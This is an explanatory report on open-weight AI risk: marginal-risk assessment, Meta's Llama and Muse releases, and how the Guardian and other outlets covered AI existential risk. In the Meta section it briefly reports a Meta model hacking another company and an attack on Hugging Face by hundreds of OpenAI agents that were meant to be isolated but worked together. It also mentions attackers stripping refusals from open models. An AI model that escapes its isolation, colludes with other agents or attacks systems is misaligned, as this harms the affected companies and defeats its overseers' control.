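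*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a method for assessing the risks of open models. An assessor names a specific threat, works out how bad it is already and how well existing defences cope, and then asks what the open model changes and how easily defenders could adapt. The researchers checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most did not measure the added risk. A study might show, for example, that a model could explain how a dangerous virus spreads, but not check whether the explanation was also on the internet. The method does not always favour openness, however, and the researchers concluded that open image generators had made it considerably easier to produce fake sexual images of real people.

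The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, took a similar approach in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models then available, and recommended that the government watch for signs of danger so that it could act later. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large panel of experts chaired by Bengio, noted broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure. The 2026 edition acknowledged the research and commercial benefits of open weights, especially for people with few resources. It also warned that developers cannot recall the weights once released, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

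OpenAI ran one of the more demanding tests in 2025, before it released its own open-weight models. Acting as attackers, its researchers trained a model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, OpenAI's existing closed model, and was at most slightly better at biology than open models from other developers. This is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses, since a determined attacker will remove the refusals first. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result covers only the kinds of misuse it thought to try.

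By this test, Llama 2 looks like a reasonable release, because it was well behind GPT-4 and other open models such as Falcon already existed. Llama 3.1 is a harder case, because it gave people a model close to the best closed ones without the monitoring that came with them. No major disaster followed, which counts in Meta's favour, although misuse of a downloaded model can easily go unnoticed.

Marginal risk becomes a weaker test over time, because each release becomes one of the "other tools" against which people judge the next. Ten companies could each truthfully say that their model adds very little to what is already available, yet together take the public from a harmless model to a dangerous one. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing a new model with what was available several years earlier, or by setting in advance a level of ability that no open model may reach. Neither the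 law nor the industry has settled on such a level.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta wavered on openness for about a year. In July 2025, Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025) that Zuckerberg had cited the risks of superintelligence, a sharp change from the letter of the previous summer. Meta launched Muse Spark, a proprietary model, in April 2026, after LeCun had left. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) treated the launch as a test of the company's enormous spending on AI. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

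On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough for a personal computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it came under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with none of Llama's limits on who may use it or for what. Zuckerberg published his essay the same day. The timing was awkward, because one of Meta's models had hacked another company only days before (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

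On 15 October Meta released a much bigger model, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, can carry out long software projects by itself, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so Meta has not made Apache 2.0 its general rule. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that it met the release thresholds in the company's own risk framework. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". That order matters more than it would for a hosted model, which Meta could still withdraw if outside experts found a problem in the report.

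Meta's argument has changed along with its models. Clegg had said that the systems people feared did not exist. Zuckerberg now expects superintelligence within a few years and accepts that humans could lose control of it. In the August essay, he proposes having many AI systems, with different owners and goals, that keep one another in check. The July attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this, because hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together. But those agents all came from one company and had similar tasks, so the attack does not show how rivals' agents would behave. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems afterwards.

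He is least convincing on biological weapons. He admits there is little history to go on and says Meta should change its strategy if harmful cases start to appear. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an open model would already be on thousands of computers by the time a harmful case appeared, and a new strategy would apply only to the next model. He also proposes stricter control of dangerous materials, which would help whichever models people use, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

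Meta's claim to have the most capable open-weight model applies only to the United States. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. Fortune (2026) named DeepSeek and Moonshot as the Chinese developers catching up with the leading American models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wants the US government to lower barriers for American open models so that they can compete. In the essay he asks in particular for looser limits on training data and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), both of which would save Meta money.

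The Chinese models strengthen Meta's case on marginal risk. If people can already download a better model, Muse Spark Open adds less danger than it would have alone, and an American ban on such releases would leave the Chinese models in circulation. But Meta could no longer point to a better model if it built the best open one in the world, which Zuckerberg says he wants American companies to do.

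## What independent evidence shows of the Guardian's coverage

No published study appears to examine how the Guardian covered LeCun or Llama. The closest is *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics (LSE) on how British newspapers wrote about existential risk between 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 30 May 2023. The sample ends two weeks before LeCun's remarks in Paris and seven weeks before Llama 2. It shows how the Guardian approached AI doom just before those events, but offers no evidence of how the newspaper treated LeCun.

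### How much the paper wrote about existential risk

Horváthová searched a newspaper database for articles that mentioned AI together with a term such as "existential threat", "extinction", "doomsday" or "superintelligence". The search returned 423 articles, and removing accidental matches left 196 from 33 newspapers. The Guardian published 30 of these, or about 15%, slightly fewer than the Daily Mail (32) and the Independent (31) but many more than the Times (19). The counts combine Sunday papers with their daily counterparts, so the Guardian's total includes any Observer articles.

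Those 30 articles were not all about AI doom. Most articles in the sample mentioned existential risk only in passing, and Horváthová's definition also included autonomous weapons. The count does not distinguish between a column mocking the idea of extinction and a report that takes it seriously.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British newspapers between January and May 2023, including 97 from the Guardian and about 30 from the Daily Mail. Since the two newspapers published almost the same number of articles mentioning existential risk, the subject may well have taken up a much smaller share of the Guardian's AI coverage than of the Mail's. The comparison is rough because Roe and Perkins required an AI term in the headline and Horváthová did not.

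Roe and Perkins read each headline and assigned it to a theme:

| Theme of headline | Guardian (97) | All newspapers (671) |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 32% | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 37% | 26% |
| Harm or failure that AI can cause | 14% | 11% |
| Benefits of AI | 5% | 13% |
| Journalist tries out AI | 6% | 4% |
| Humour | 5% | 4% |

The Guardian's share of danger headlines was well below that of the Times (47%) and the Daily Star (50%). It was only a little below the average, and the gap would have closed if Roe and Perkins had classified five Guardian headlines differently. The Guardian stood out more for having the smallest share of headlines about AI's benefits of any newspaper in the study. Roe and Perkins also suggested that it leaned towards covering ethical problems, because of its headlines about harms and failures. Their figures give this little support, since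 the Independent and the Daily Mail both had higher shares of such headlines.

"Impending danger" is a much broader category than extinction. Roe and Perkins's examples include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Horváthová cites the 37% figure as evidence that newspapers had begun to worry about AI taking over, but the category is too broad for the figure to support that claim.

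*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, which includes LeCun's best-known remarks of 2023 and several Llama releases. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles that reported harmful effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. The Guardian published 803 of the 2,114 British articles, or 38%. That share is inflated because the researchers' software could not collect paywalled articles and the Guardian is free to read.

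Among the British articles, 38% reported malicious uses such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 37% reported economic or environmental harm. Only 19% reported safety failures and limitations, a category that covers both machines pursuing their own goals and ordinary unreliability. Allaham and colleagues give these figures by country, not by newspaper, so the Guardian's could differ. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) treats existential threats as a separate category and puts them at only 9% of European coverage of AI risks, even though that was among the highest shares of the six regions compared.

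*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier research on the years before ChatGPT, most of which found coverage positive overall but growing slightly more critical. One study it discusses analysed 3,098 articles from the Guardian and three American outlets between 2010 and 2021. The study tracked biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, but not extinction. It therefore gives some reason to think that the Guardian was already reporting AI's faults before 2023, but no reason to think that it took either side on AI doom.

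### Scepticism from outside the industry

Horváthová chose five of her 196 articles for close reading, one each from the Daily Mail, the Independent, the Guardian, the Times and the Scottish newspaper the Herald. Using critical discourse analysis, she examined each article's wording, then whom the writer quoted and for what audience, and finally how the text fitted into wider relations of power.

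The Guardian article, headed "The apocalypse isn't coming", was an opinion column of 15 May 2023 by the novelist and essayist Stephen Marche. According to Horváthová, Marche called talk of human extinction "silly" and "a distraction", and compared the claims about AI with earlier hype about cryptocurrency and the office-rental company WeWork. He argued that talk of AI doom was a form of advertising that technology companies could use to win credibility and investment. He thought the real problems, such as misinformation and economic inequality, were older than AI and needed regulation.

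Horváthová describes herself as left-wing and opposed to discussion that focuses on distant and abstract outcomes of AI. She says she began the project because she had noticed this focus in newspapers, and admits that her views limit her ability to criticise articles she agrees with. Marche's column is clearly one of them, and she says it was the only one of the five to question the motives of people warning about extinction. But she does criticise it for ending with the claim that AI is "alien" and that even its engineers do not fully understand it.

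Her summary of the column is probably reliable, since anyone can check it against the original. Her general conclusion, that British newspapers sensationalise existential risk and rely too much on industry figures, is much less reliable, because five articles are too few to support it and the only one from the Guardian is an exception.

Marche agrees with LeCun that AI will not wipe out humanity but disagrees with him about much else, so his column does not show the Guardian taking LeCun's side. Marche was attacking technology companies, and LeCun worked for one. Marche thought that talk of doom helped to sell AI, whereas by 2026 LeCun was calling it the worst marketing campaign imaginable. LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match people, while Marche objected to treating "statistical pattern-making" as if it were a person. Marche also wanted regulators to deal with the effect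 of social media algorithms on mental health, an unwelcome subject for Meta, which owns Facebook.

On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Guardian published a report by Johana Bhuiyan on how the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic risk helps business. Horváthová cites it to support her own argument that this emphasis could benefit AI companies and, through them, the British economy, but the report is outside her sample and she does not analyse it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, lists another Guardian report, published two days earlier, in which an expert called doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger that AI already poses.

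These two reports are better evidence about the newsroom than Marche's column, because they are news. They suggest that Guardian reporters thought it worth asking who gains from talk of catastrophe. The same question applies to Meta, which gained from the opposite message. But researchers chose these articles because they suited the researchers' arguments, so they can't be treated as a fair sample of what the Guardian published.

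The Guardian also published warnings of AI doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes two Guardian articles from 2023 on the best and worst that AI might bring. The second article's headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." Steve Rose of the Guardian wrote in a post he later deleted that the worst-case article had so far drawn five times as many readers as the best-case one. A newspaper that depends on readers therefore had a commercial reason to print frightening articles about AI, whatever its journalists thought of the argument. In October 2026 the Guardian published the interview in which Hinton defended his estimate of the risk.

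The Guardian also reported Meta's case. In *Meta exec ... compares AI fears to past ‘moral panic’*, Hogg (2023) wrote for Fortune that Meta's Nick Clegg had warned against premature calls to regulate AI, and credited the story to both the Times and the Guardian. Hogg took Clegg's remark that there had been "moral panics about radio, the bicycle, the internet" from the Times alone, so it does not show what the Guardian printed.

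Clegg's comparison is a weak argument because it counts only the fears that did not come true. He had a better example in the ten-year-old forecast that self-driving vehicles would replace America's truck drivers by 2023. Its failure is a good reason to doubt confident predictions about when AI will do something, but it has little bearing on how dangerous a very capable AI would be.

### Does talk of doom distract people?

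Other writers shared Marche's view that extinction is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a Washington Post article a week later that called existential risk "purely hypothetical". All these writers assume that attention is limited and that people who worry about extinction will therefore worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs.

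*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third included only Americans, and the second had equal numbers of British and American participants. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risk, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

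Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but not less worried about present harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely.

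One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance. But only the second experiment had British participants, so the failure to repeat the result among Americans is a little less reassuring about readers of British newspapers.

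The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that frightening headlines displace readers' other worries. But they measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, whereas newspaper readers see such headlines for years. They also did not test effects on institutions. Ministers have limited time and research councils have limited money, so either could neglect present harms even if the public still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions.

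Bhuiyan's report was about a government's priorities, so the experiments barely weaken its argument. They weaken Marche's column more if he meant that the public was being distracted. If he meant that companies use the fear of extinction to keep regulators busy, testing that would require evidence of what regulators did.

### Two godfathers against one

Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the Guardian. They used software to label every sentence about AI by the kind of situation it described. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-generated images counts as a warning with the artists as speakers. After the release, media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles centred more on experts and political leaders and connected AI more closely with danger.

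A few experts get most of this attention. Ryazanov and colleagues cite work by Brennen and colleagues, who found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both Britain and the United States. Horváthová's list of the people whom journalists quoted or mentioned most in the articles she read closely includes Hinton, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, but not LeCun.

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a prize and later disagreed about whether AI could cause human extinction, which gives journalists with limited space an easy contrast. Headlines from 2026 call both LeCun and Bengio an "AI godfather", but report that LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction while Bengio warns of it. In a 2023 TIME interview, LeCun explained why he thought Hinton was wrong. Hogg made the same kind of contrast with another sceptic, Andrew Ng, following Ng's suspicions about big technology companies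 with Hinton's reply that he had left Google to speak freely. Nobody appears to have counted how often news outlets set LeCun against Hinton and Bengio, and we cannot tell from these examples whether the Guardian did.

The pairing is useful because it shows readers that people who understand neural networks equally well disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Nobody can therefore settle the matter by pointing to technical expertise. A report that quoted only Hinton and Bengio, or only LeCun, would hide this disagreement.

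The two-to-one split against LeCun, which many readers will notice, is very weak evidence of who is right. Bengio had given the danger almost no thought before he tried ChatGPT. If he had never changed his mind, LeCun would not have been outnumbered, but the arguments about subgoals and guardrails would be just as strong. A short article that gives each man one alarming or soothing sentence leaves out those arguments, the only part of the disagreement that readers could judge.

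Three prize-winners are also a poor sample of experts. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. That is lower than Hinton's 10% to 20%, but far higher than someone as unconcerned as LeCun would give. The survey predates ChatGPT, and opinions have probably changed since.

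Experts also disagree about more than the odds of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes AI experts on what they see as the main misconception about catastrophic risk. One said the biggest danger was people ruling it out. Another thought the current approach would not lead to general AI at all, and a third was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The third expert has more in common with Marche than with any of the godfathers, and a story about which godfather is right would leave that view out.
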